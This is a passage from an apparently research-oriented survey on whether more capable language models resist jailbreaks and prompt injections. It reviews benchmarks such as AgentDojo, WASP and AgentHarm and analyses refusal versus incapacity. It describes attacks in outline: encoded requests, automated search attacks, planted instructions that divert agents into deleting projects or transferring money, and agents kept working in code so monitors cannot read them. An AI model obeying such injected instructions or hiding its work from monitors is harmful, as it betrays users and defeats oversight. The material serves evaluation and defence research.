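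Five benchmarks are too few to establish such a pattern, and length could instead explain the losses. The largest average loss, about 25%, was on CloningScenarios, a set of multi-step questions about DNA cloning. Reasoning helped less on these questions than on GPQA, but they are long, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them. The median was at most about 2,200 on the other benchmarks. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more tokens generally caused larger losses.

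CloningScenarios also accounts for most of the accuracy that Opus 4.6 still lost at maximum thinking. Its accuracy there fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of 24.5%, while the average loss on the other four benchmarks was only 3.5%. The overall loss of 7.7% therefore combines a large loss on the longest questions with almost none on most of the others.

The preliminary agent test suggests that long tasks remain a problem for strong models. The agent did 30 tasks under each of nine jailbreaks. Its score fell by an average of 40%, from 58.6% without a jailbreak to about 35%. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

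At first the agent decoded its instructions and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could read. The researchers therefore told it to keep working in code, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the code. The 40% loss comes from partly following a difficult instruction, and a more skilled attacker might lose less. One of the nine attacks also interfered with the task instructions, so not all of the loss is due to the difficulty of working under a jailbreak.

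All these figures measure the share of a model's *uc* that remains under attack. Because the questions were harmless, the figures don't measure how often the model would refuse a harmful request. Most of the jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful exchanges. But the strongest automated attack evaded the classifiers for 92% to 100% of harmful test prompts, and the protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy.

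### Why model size made no difference in the Llama tests

Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement in more capable models. Across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the jailbreak tax stayed similarly high for most attacks. On biology questions, the attacks that most often got an answer from the largest model tended to have the highest tax.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. None of the eight types that Nikolić and colleagues tested used a code. Several, including PAIR, which reduced accuracy the most, rewrite or translate the request, and this can lose information needed to answer it. In the Claude study, every jailbreak puts the question into a fixed template or code, which preserves all the information for a model that can extract it. Greater ability should therefore help much more with these attacks.

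The Llama models may also all be no more capable than the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, and the tax may start to fall only above that level. Without an attack, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% on the WMDP biology questions and Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of questions and different prompts. On school maths, the two larger Llama models scored 93.9% and 95.1%, so there is little difference in ability between them to test.

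Differences in prompting could add to the contrast between the Claude and Llama results. The Claude study kept the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak, and the strongest models gained most from instructions to decode first. The Llama tests used a single answer format, which could make a strong model look more impaired than it would with a better prompt.

The answered questions may also have differed in difficulty, as discussed earlier, because the three Llama models refused at different rates to begin with. When told not to answer school maths, the largest refused 78.3% of the time and the middle one 99.6%. Running the rewriting attacks on the Claude models, and the codes on the Llama models, would help separate these explanations.

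The two results are compatible if more capable models lose less performance when they have to work out what an attack says, but can't repair a question that the attack has damaged. The jailbreak tax would then fall with capability only for attacks where the obstacle is understanding the prompt.

### Whether safety training catches up

If models keep getting better at reading coded requests, success should rise at first. It may fall later if they also learn to refuse those requests. The formula shows when this happens. From one model to the next, useful success changes by this factor:

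change = (*u*₂*c*₂ / *u*₁*c*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) / (1 − *r*₁)

In the earlier example, *uc* rises from 0.10 for the weak model to 0.855 for the strong one, a factor of 8.55. Willingness, 1 − *r*, falls from 90% to 30%, a factor of 3. Useful success therefore rises from 9% to about 26%, a factor of 2.85, even though safety training has improved greatly.

The next model can't repeat that gain, because *uc* can't exceed 1 and so can grow from 0.855 by a factor of at most 1.17. If willingness drops below about 25.7%, useful success has to fall. A model with perfect understanding and skill that refused 98% of the time would have a useful success rate of 2%. But the fall depends entirely on the refusal rate *r* continuing to rise. If *r* stayed at 70%, success would climb to 30% and remain there.

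*r* can rise if models come to recognise harm in coded text as they learn to read it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for signs of this with a probe of the models' internal activations. The probe still detected harm when an attack used role-play, but its signal collapsed for heavy encodings that the model couldn't decode. Kwon recorded a prediction that this blind spot would shrink steadily with scale, but tests on models of three sizes then refuted it.

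This is limited evidence against assuming that recognition of harm keeps pace with ability. Kwon calls the work exploratory and reports that the results for individual encodings can't be compared across models. The main experiments used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The probe responded much more weakly to harmful requests whose wording differed from its training examples, so a low reading on coded text might partly reflect unfamiliar wording. The test measured internal readings, not how often attacks succeeded. Refuting a *steady* decline also doesn't rule out an uneven one.

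Results from newer models suggest the opposite. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study with the five-judge panel mentioned earlier, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. One family of attacks applies six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and role-play, to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, the panel confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. The other attacks in the table use ordinary language. Persuasion reframes the request once, while TAP uses the target's replies to search for a wording that works.

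| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Incapacity probably doesn't explain the tiny rates in the first row. The Claude study from May found that the more capable models had effectively solved several common encodings, and Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in that study. A model that can read a coded request but almost never gives harmful help is probably refusing or being blocked by a filter. This inference relies on results from harmless questions and older models, because Franco did not measure whether the targets understood the disguised requests.

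The 0.17% rate may not be comparable with the 2023 rates of 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34% for GPT-4, which together with it would suggest that attack success rises with capability and then falls. The 34% comes from one encoding in which the answer was also in code, while Franco describes the disguises as transformations of the request. If the answers were in plain text, the better comparison is with the tests by Wei and colleagues in which only the request was encoded, where the rates were 0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude v1.3. Success may still have risen and then fallen, but the GPT-4 peak is only three harmful answers out of 32, and Claude v1.3, Anthropic's 2023 model, shows no peak.

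The judging also differed. Wei and colleagues read every response themselves, while the five-judge panel saw only responses that an automated scorer had flagged. The panel's count would leave out any successes the scorer missed, so the true rates could be higher.

Progress against disguises doesn't carry over to all the other attacks in the table. Persuasion and TAP use plain language that all three models can follow, so the models differ on these attacks mostly in how willing they are to comply. Combined, the two attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a different attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase.

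Much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not replying at all. It gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of attempts across the two attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded about equally often against both models, which suggests that Fable 5 was not much harder to jailbreak when it did reply. The advantage is still real, because the definition of robustness used here counts an empty response to a harmful request as a refusal.

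The evidence that attack success rises with capability is good but narrow, since it comes mainly from two OpenAI models and one encoding. A later fall is plausible for well-known disguises, which developers have had years to train against, but it may not extend to new ones. In the Claude study, some elaborate codes got past the classifiers for 52% to 92% of harmful prompts, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That loss should shrink as models get better at decoding, so success with such codes could still be rising while success with familiar ones is close to zero.

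To trace the whole curve, a tester would need to run the same codes and requests on successive models from one developer, with harmless questions in the same codes as controls. If safety training is catching up, the models should first get better at understanding the controls, and later refuse more of the coded harmful requests. Some of the codes should be newer than the latest model's training data, or the refusals might only show that the developer had trained the model to refuse the old codes.

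## Agents that are hijacked but cannot finish the attacker's task

In the prompt injection task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the attack succeeded as soon as the model obeyed the planted command. An *agent*, a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a browser or an email account, may have to do much more before an attack succeeds. If a comment on a web page tells it to delete the user's project, the agent has to abandon the user's task, find the right settings page and take several correct actions in a row, so it can obey the attacker and still fail to delete the project.

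The rate of completed attacks is again a product of three stages. Let *e* be the chance that the agent reads the injected instruction, *d* the chance that it starts to follow an instruction it has read, and *f* the chance that it finishes what it has started:

completed attacks = *e* × *d* × *f*

The product of the first two factors is the *diversion rate*. When a test records both diversion and completion, dividing the completion rate by the diversion rate gives *f*. For example, if injections divert an agent in 30% of runs and it completes the attacker's task in 3%, it finishes one in ten of the attacker's tasks it starts. A test that records only completion would give the same 3% to an agent that ignores 97% of injections and carries out all the rest.

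### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) records whether an agent completes the attacker's task, but not whether the agent was diverted towards it. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. A program checks the state of the simulated accounts after each run, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

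The benchmark has three metrics. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without any of the side effects the attacker wanted. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share in which it achieves the attacker's goal. These are the results for five of the ten models:

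| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

More useful models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues call this potentially unsurprising, because models with low utility often fail at the attacker's goal even when the injection works. Strong models sometimes fail this way too. One attacker goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o never achieved it, often because it did only one of the two.

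Without a record of diversion, the metrics can't confirm this explanation, and some results fit it poorly. Command-R+ and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about as many user tasks under attack as without it. If injections had often led them into failed attempts at the attacker's goal, they should have solved fewer, as Llama 3 70B did. The attack includes an invitation to return to the user's task, so the two models may have done that after failing. They may also never have read the injection. AgentDojo places injections in the tool outputs that the user's task requires, so an agent that goes wrong early may not open the email or web page that contains the attack. The low attack success rate would then come from a low *e*.

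Skill can't explain Claude 3 Opus's low attack success rate either. The model was almost as useful as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

### WASP and "security by incompetence"

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents are diverted separately from whether they complete the attacker's task. The agents browse private copies of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can post only what an ordinary user could. There are 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum, including deleting the user's project and changing the email address on the user's account. Each goal is tested with two easy user tasks, such as posting a comment, and in two formats, plain text and inside a link, for a total of 84 cases.

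GPT-4o measures diversion by reading the agent's reasoning and actions and judging whether the agent left the user's task at any point. A program measures completion by checking whether the site ended up as the attacker wanted. The table below gives both rates for every model and setup in the main results. The counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages, assuming the judge recorded a diversion in every completed attack.

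| Model | Setup | Diverted | Completed | Completed among diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Page as text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 2 of 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Page as text, warning | 33.3% | 2.4% | 2 of 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Tool outputs | 53.6% | 0% | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-4o | Page as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o | Page as text, warning | 16.7% | 0% | 0 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | Text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 3 of 36 |
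| GPT-4o | Text and screenshots, warning | 22.6% | 1.2% | 1 of 19 |
| o1 | Tool outputs, system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 14 of 72 |
| o1 | Tool outputs, developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 13 of 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Desktop screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 5 of 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Desktop screenshots, warning | 51.2% | 2.4% | 2 of 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 3 of 45 |
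| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop screenshots, warning | 50.0% | 3.6% | 3 of 42 |

The "warning" is a system prompt that discourages the agent from obeying instructions on web pages. In the "tool outputs" setups, the model receives the page through a channel it was trained to rank below the user's instructions. The two o1 rows differ in the type of message used to describe the agent's tools.

Injections diverted OpenAI's o1 in up to 85.7% of cases, but it completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7%, which is about one in five of the cases where it was diverted. For GPT-4o with screenshots and a warning, the rates were 22.6% and 1.2%, so it finished about one in nineteen. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" in the abstract of the conference version.

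The ratio for GPT-4o rests on one completed attack out of 19, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 26%. These two rows alone therefore don't establish that o1 completes a larger share of the attacks that divert it. The two models also ran in different setups. GPT-4o-mini is a better comparison because it ran with tool outputs, as o1 did. It completed none of the 45 attacks that diverted it, while o1 completed 14 of 72, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o-mini also solved only 29.8% of the easy user tasks in that setup, compared with 70.2% for o1, so a lack of skill is a good explanation for its failure to complete the attacks.

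Completion rates alone can also mislead for GPT-4o-mini with tool outputs. It completed the attacker's task in 0% of cases, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o reading pages as text without a warning. But injections diverted GPT-4o-mini in 53.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 32.1%. If both agents became able to finish every attack they started and nothing else changed, these would be their completion rates, and GPT-4o would be the safer of the two.

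### Why diverted agents stop short

A low *f* doesn't always mean that the agent lacked skill. Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled GPT-4o's actions on one user task, run with screenshots and no warning. In nearly half the runs, its first action after encountering the injection served the attacker. In some of these runs it later went back to the user's task. In others it took irrelevant actions, such as clicking on the wrong element, while its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. Only the irrelevant actions show incompetence, since an agent that goes back to the user's task has resisted late, or at least dropped the attacker's goal by luck.

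The attack itself can also make the task impossible to finish. When the attacker's goal was inside a link, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted in 81.0% of cases but never completed the attacker's task. When the goal was in plain text, it was diverted in 26.2% of cases and completed the task in 7.1%, or 3 of the 11 diversions. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that an agent working from screenshots may not see the whole link address. It would then follow the link without learning what the attacker wanted. A more skilled agent with the same view of the screen would have the same problem, but a small change to the attack or the browser could remove it.

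Results on ordinary web tasks support the explanation that hijacked agents fail to finish the attacker's task because they lack the skill. On a set of harder, harmless tasks on the same sites, GPT-4o solved 14% or 19% depending on the setup, o1 solved 21%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from desktop screenshots solved 2%. But these tasks differ from the attacker's. A closer control would be to have the user ask directly for the attacker's actions, such as deleting a project, since an agent that can't do this for its user is very unlikely to manage it for an attacker.

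### AgentHarm's harmless counterparts

AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024), the benchmark of harmful jobs, has a control of this kind, although in its tests the user is the attacker. Each harmful job has a harmless counterpart that requires similar steps. Besides the overall score and the refusal rate, the benchmark reports the average score on runs the agent did not refuse.

This last figure separates skill from refusal in much the same way as the completion rate among diverted runs. If refused runs score zero, then:

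score when not refused = overall score / (1 − refusal rate)

Here are two invented models with the same overall score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on harmful jobs | 20% | 20% |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 10% |
| Score when not refused | 80% | 22% |
| Score on harmless counterparts | 85% | 25% |

Model A is skilled and usually refuses, while Model B rarely refuses and does badly at everything. As with the jailbreak tax, the refused tasks may differ in difficulty from the rest, so a tester should compare each harmful task the model attempted with the harmless version of the same task. If the model does much worse on the harmful version, it may have held back partway through, or an attack may have reduced its skill. The formula is also slightly inaccurate when an agent completes a few steps before it refuses, because those steps may earn credit.

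The same breakdown could show whether caution or incapacity lay behind Llama-3.1-8B's safe AgentHarm score in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### Injections the agent need not read

An agent can also pass an injection test because its task doesn't require it to pay attention to the injected text. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They also noticed a weakness in the test. The user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue, which it can do without reading the issue description that contains the injection.

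They therefore changed the user's request so that the right comment depended on the description. They also gave the issues less conspicuous titles and rewrote the injections, in some cases having another model revise them after each failure. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the strengthened attacks succeeded in 17% of cases, or 8% when the agent had WASP's warning prompt. The failure of the original attacks was therefore poor evidence about how a model would respond to an injection it had to process. It is unclear from these results how much of the increase came from making the agent read the description, because the titles and injections changed too.

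Some defences hide the injected text from the agent. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced all user-written text on the WASP sites with placeholders, which the agent could open if needed. No attack diverted any of the four OpenAI models they tested, and the agents never needed human approval for an action. Kolluri and colleagues point out that WASP's user tasks don't depend on the hidden text, so the agents didn't need to open it.

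Such a defence protects the agent by bringing *e* to zero, but the result doesn't measure *d*, the model's tendency to follow an injection once it reads one. The protection is also easiest to provide when the task doesn't depend on the hidden text. For tasks that do, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues have a separate, isolated model read the text and return only a restricted answer, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this design. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, such as a false "yes" to the question of whether the agent has found the right project.

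### Agents that do nothing

An agent can also score zero because it hesitates to act. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt, and no attack succeeded. In the transcripts they inspected, the agent often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. When they added a system prompt telling it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification, seven fixed attacks together succeeded on 1.5% of the cases.

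Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks that people and automated methods had developed by trial and error, then tried all of them on the banking tasks. At least one attack succeeded in 97.6% of cases. The original result of zero therefore reflected both the agent's hesitation and the weakness of the fixed attacks, though the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

Hesitation can be a useful safeguard, because an agent that asks before it transfers money gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. A tester can check whether the agent is responding to the attack by counting how often it hesitates over the same user tasks without an injection. If it hesitates as often, its caution is general. The protection then lasts only until a developer tells the agent to be more decisive, and in the meantime the hesitation burdens users. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring that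 burden by counting the human approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. They also warn that people who are asked for approval often may start granting it without much thought.

Safety training can produce an even less useful kind of inaction, in which the model ignores the user's request too. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) examined SecAlign, an existing method that trains models to ignore instructions in untrusted material. Its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the material, and the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the last instruction could be the user's own request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply. SecAlign reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks the model solved when there was no attack from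 59.8% to 6.2%.

Chen and colleagues varied the position of the practice injections and used the model's own answers as training examples. The new version had an attack success rate of 1.9% and solved 84.5% of the user tasks. The earlier version had a slightly lower attack success rate but could barely do its job. The new version's result is much stronger evidence of resistance, because it started from the same model and could clearly still act.

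### Whether newer agents finish more

A 2026 revision of *Meta-SecAlign* includes WASP results for several newer models. It also gives the share of 37 ordinary web tasks that each agent solved with no attack, which serves as a rough check on skill:

| Model | Diverted | Completed | Completed among diverted | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.4% | 2 of 15 | 32.4% |
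| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.2% | 2.4% | 2 of 17 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 14.3% | 12 of 37 | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1 of 1 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | none diverted | 59.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about a third of the attacks that diverted it, a larger share than any agent in the original WASP results, so inability protected it less. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 rarely completed the attacker's task because the attacks almost never diverted them. They solved most of the ordinary tasks, so a general inability to use the sites can't explain their low rates. But the two were diverted only once between them, which is far too few times to estimate how often they would finish an attacker's task once diverted. Chen and colleagues also caution that commercial systems may include hidden defences outside the model.

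Studies that report only diversion can't settle the question. Kolluri and colleagues ran WASP on undefended agents and counted any diversion as a successful attack. Over all 84 cases, their figures come to about 32% for both GPT-4o and o1, 35% for o3-mini and 37% for o4-mini. These rates are far higher than WASP's completion rates, mostly because the definition of success is broader rather than because attacks became more effective. The o1 figure is also well below the 58% and 86% diversion rates in the original study, so diversion depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

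Zhang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on newer agents. They scored ten models on 130 AgentDojo cases under two rules. The strict rule requires the attacker's exact goal, and the relaxed one also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or missing details, such as a transfer to the wrong account. These are five of the results, from the experiments without their defence:

| Model | Attempted or completed | Completed |
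|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Every model that made any attempts completed the attack in at least nine in ten of the cases with an attempt. This is much higher than WASP's one in five, but the two ratios measure different things. WASP counts an agent as diverted as soon as it leaves the user's task. Zhang and colleagues' relaxed rule counts only agents that attempt the harmful action, so it excludes runs where the agent left the user's task but never made an attempt.

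Each case also counts as completed if any of seven attacks worked, which hides individual failures. If an agent attempts the harmful action under all seven attacks, and each attempt independently has a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)^7, or about 94%. The near-perfect ratios could therefore come from agents that fail most of their attempts.

Such failures offer little protection against an attacker who can try several injections. Claude Opus 4.7 can do some of the attacker's tasks, despite its result of zero. When Zhang and colleagues used their pool of adapted attacks on the banking tasks, Opus 4.7 carried out the attacker's goal in 14.3% of cases. To learn how often newer agents complete the attacker's task once diverted, testers would need to report diversion and completion for each attempt, including on goals that take many steps.

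## Comparing robustness across models of different capability

Researchers can test whether more capable models are harder to attack by correlating a measure of capability with attack success rate across many models. A negative correlation means that attacks tend to succeed less often against more capable models. The correlations reported so far are mostly weak, come from few models, and use success rates that don't distinguish refusal from incapacity.

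### The Gray Swan competitions

The largest data sets come from Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public contests in which people attack AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its policies, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Instructions planted in material the agent read worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat.

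The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models and compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar GPQA scores but very different robustness, and GPT-4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

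A second contest used only planted instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

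The correlation between GPQA score and attack success rate was −0.31 (p = 0.3). If the two were unrelated, about 30% of samples would show a correlation at least this strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

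Within the Claude family, attack success did fall with capability, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and Haiku ran with thinking on while the other two ran with it off. An attack succeeds only if the model takes the harmful action and its final message passes a second check. Among attempts where the model took the harmful action, the message passed 41.9% of the time for Haiku, 37.1% for Sonnet and 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the models took the harmful action in roughly 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts. More than half of Opus's advantage over Haiku therefore seems to arise after the model has taken the harmful action, perhaps because Opus more often mentions what it did.

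### Why a handful of models settles little

Two smaller studies used the number of parameters in place of a capability score. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an attack that explores several conversations at once and adapts to the target's replies. It tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours from each of ten models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prompts to each of seven small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges in the last column below come from a standard approximation and show which true correlations are compatible with each result:

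| Study | Models | Compared with attack success | Correlation | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 | GPQA score | −0.31 | 0.3 | −0.74 to 0.29 |
| Young | 10 | Parameters | −0.12 | 0.74 | −0.70 to 0.55 |
| Niloy and Rahaman | 7 | Parameters | −0.64 | 0.12 | −0.94 to 0.22 |

All three ranges include zero, but they also include strong negative correlations. With seven models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study with so few models would usually miss a true correlation of −0.64, so the non-significant results leave open whether model size matters.

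The correlation also depends on one model. Young's ten models include Kimi K2 twice, with and without extended thinking. Both versions have the same number of parameters, but attacks succeeded 42% of the time with thinking and 97% without. Leaving out the thinking version turns the correlation positive, at about 0.22 when calculated from the published rates. Attacks also succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on six of the ten models, so the attack was too strong to reveal differences among them.

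In Niloy and Rahaman's data, the sign of the correlation depends on what counts as harm. Their success rate includes answers that the judge labelled partly harmful, with heavy caveats or missing detail. Counting only fully harmful answers changes the correlation from −0.64 to about +0.32. This would fit a pattern in which larger models comply less often but give more useful answers when they do. But each model gave only 1 to 22 fully harmful answers, and one of the seven models also served as the judge, so the reversal could easily be noise.

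### How two trends can cancel out

Even a precise correlation of zero, from hundreds of models, would not show that capability has no effect on robustness. In the three-stage formula, useful success is the share of attacks the model could carry out, *uc*, times its willingness, 1 − *r*. Capability can raise the first while better safety training lowers the second. Here are three invented models:

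| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks it could carry out (*uc*) | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Refusal rate when it understands (*r*) | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Useful success | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The success rate is the same for all three models, so plotting it against capability would give a flat line. But the large model could carry out four times as many attacks as the small one, and its success rate is no higher only because it refuses four times as often.

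A flat line could also mean that neither factor changes, or that differences between developers hide the effects of both, and the correlation can't distinguish these cases. Attacks also differ in how much skill they require from the target model. In AgentDojo, more useful agents tended to be easier to hijack, while the attacks in the red-team study of Fable 5 used plain language that every target could follow. Pooling both kinds of attack would average over opposite trends.

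Testing models on harmless versions of the same attacks would show how much of a low success rate comes from incapacity, but none of these correlations uses such tests. Niloy and Rahaman's judge had a separate label for responses in which the model failed to decode the request. This is a useful start, but the success rate still counts both those responses and refusals as failed attacks.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

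Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how many safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after orienting every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer.

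Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the correlation was 0.81. A developer could raise its score on one of these benchmarks just by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

On jailbreak tests, however, more capable models were somewhat less robust. The correlations between capability and safety score, where higher scores meant safer models, were −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.43 for TAP, the automated attack that searches for a wording that works, and −0.28 for an attack that appends an optimised string of characters. The 2026 contest showed the opposite trend, but both trends are weak and the models and attacks differ.

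Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low and caution that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. It also doesn't rule out an effect of incapacity on the scores. Their smallest model had half a billion parameters and could hardly have managed many of the harmful tasks. If the larger models refused more often but complied more skilfully, the two effects could have partly cancelled out, leaving a low correlation.

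They recommend designing the measure itself to control for capability, and give an example from forecasting. The Brier score rewards a model for being both accurate and *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Splitting a jailbreak score into understanding, refusal and skill follows the same logic.

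### Item response theory

A more elaborate way to compare models comes from educational testing. *Item response theory* (IRT) takes a table of pupils' right and wrong answers and estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a safety test the models are the pupils and the prompts are the questions. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a common form of the model:

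P(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's safety trait, *b* is the difficulty of the prompt, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. When θ equals *b*, the chance of a safe response is 50%. When θ exceeds *b* by 1, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3.

Because *b* adjusts for how hard each prompt is, two models that answered different prompts can still get values of θ on the same scale, as long as the formula holds for both.

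But the formula has only one trait to explain why a response was safe. Take the weak and strong models of the earlier example and label everything except useful harm as safe. The weak model is then safe 91% of the time and the strong one about 74%. If every prompt has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the fitted traits are:

θ (weak) = ln(0.91 / 0.09) ≈ 2.3

θ (strong) = ln(0.7435 / 0.2565) ≈ 1.1

The weak model gets the higher safety trait, θ, even though it refuses only 10% of the requests it understands, compared with 70% for the strong model. Adding more prompts of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them, because the labels do not distinguish incapacity from refusal and θ therefore reflects both.

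The results from Spagliardi and colleagues fit this. On each of six safety benchmarks, the rank correlation between θ and the plain share of safe responses was at least 0.97, so θ mixes robustness with incapacity wherever the plain score does. One of the six consists of the biology questions in WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, where a correct answer counts as unsafe. A model that knew no biology would therefore look safer than an expert one. IRT still greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. On a benchmark with 5,694 prompts, six chosen for each model in turn were enough to rank models almost as the full test did, with a correlation of 0.91, though the short test would also reproduce the effects of incapacity.

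### More than one safety trait

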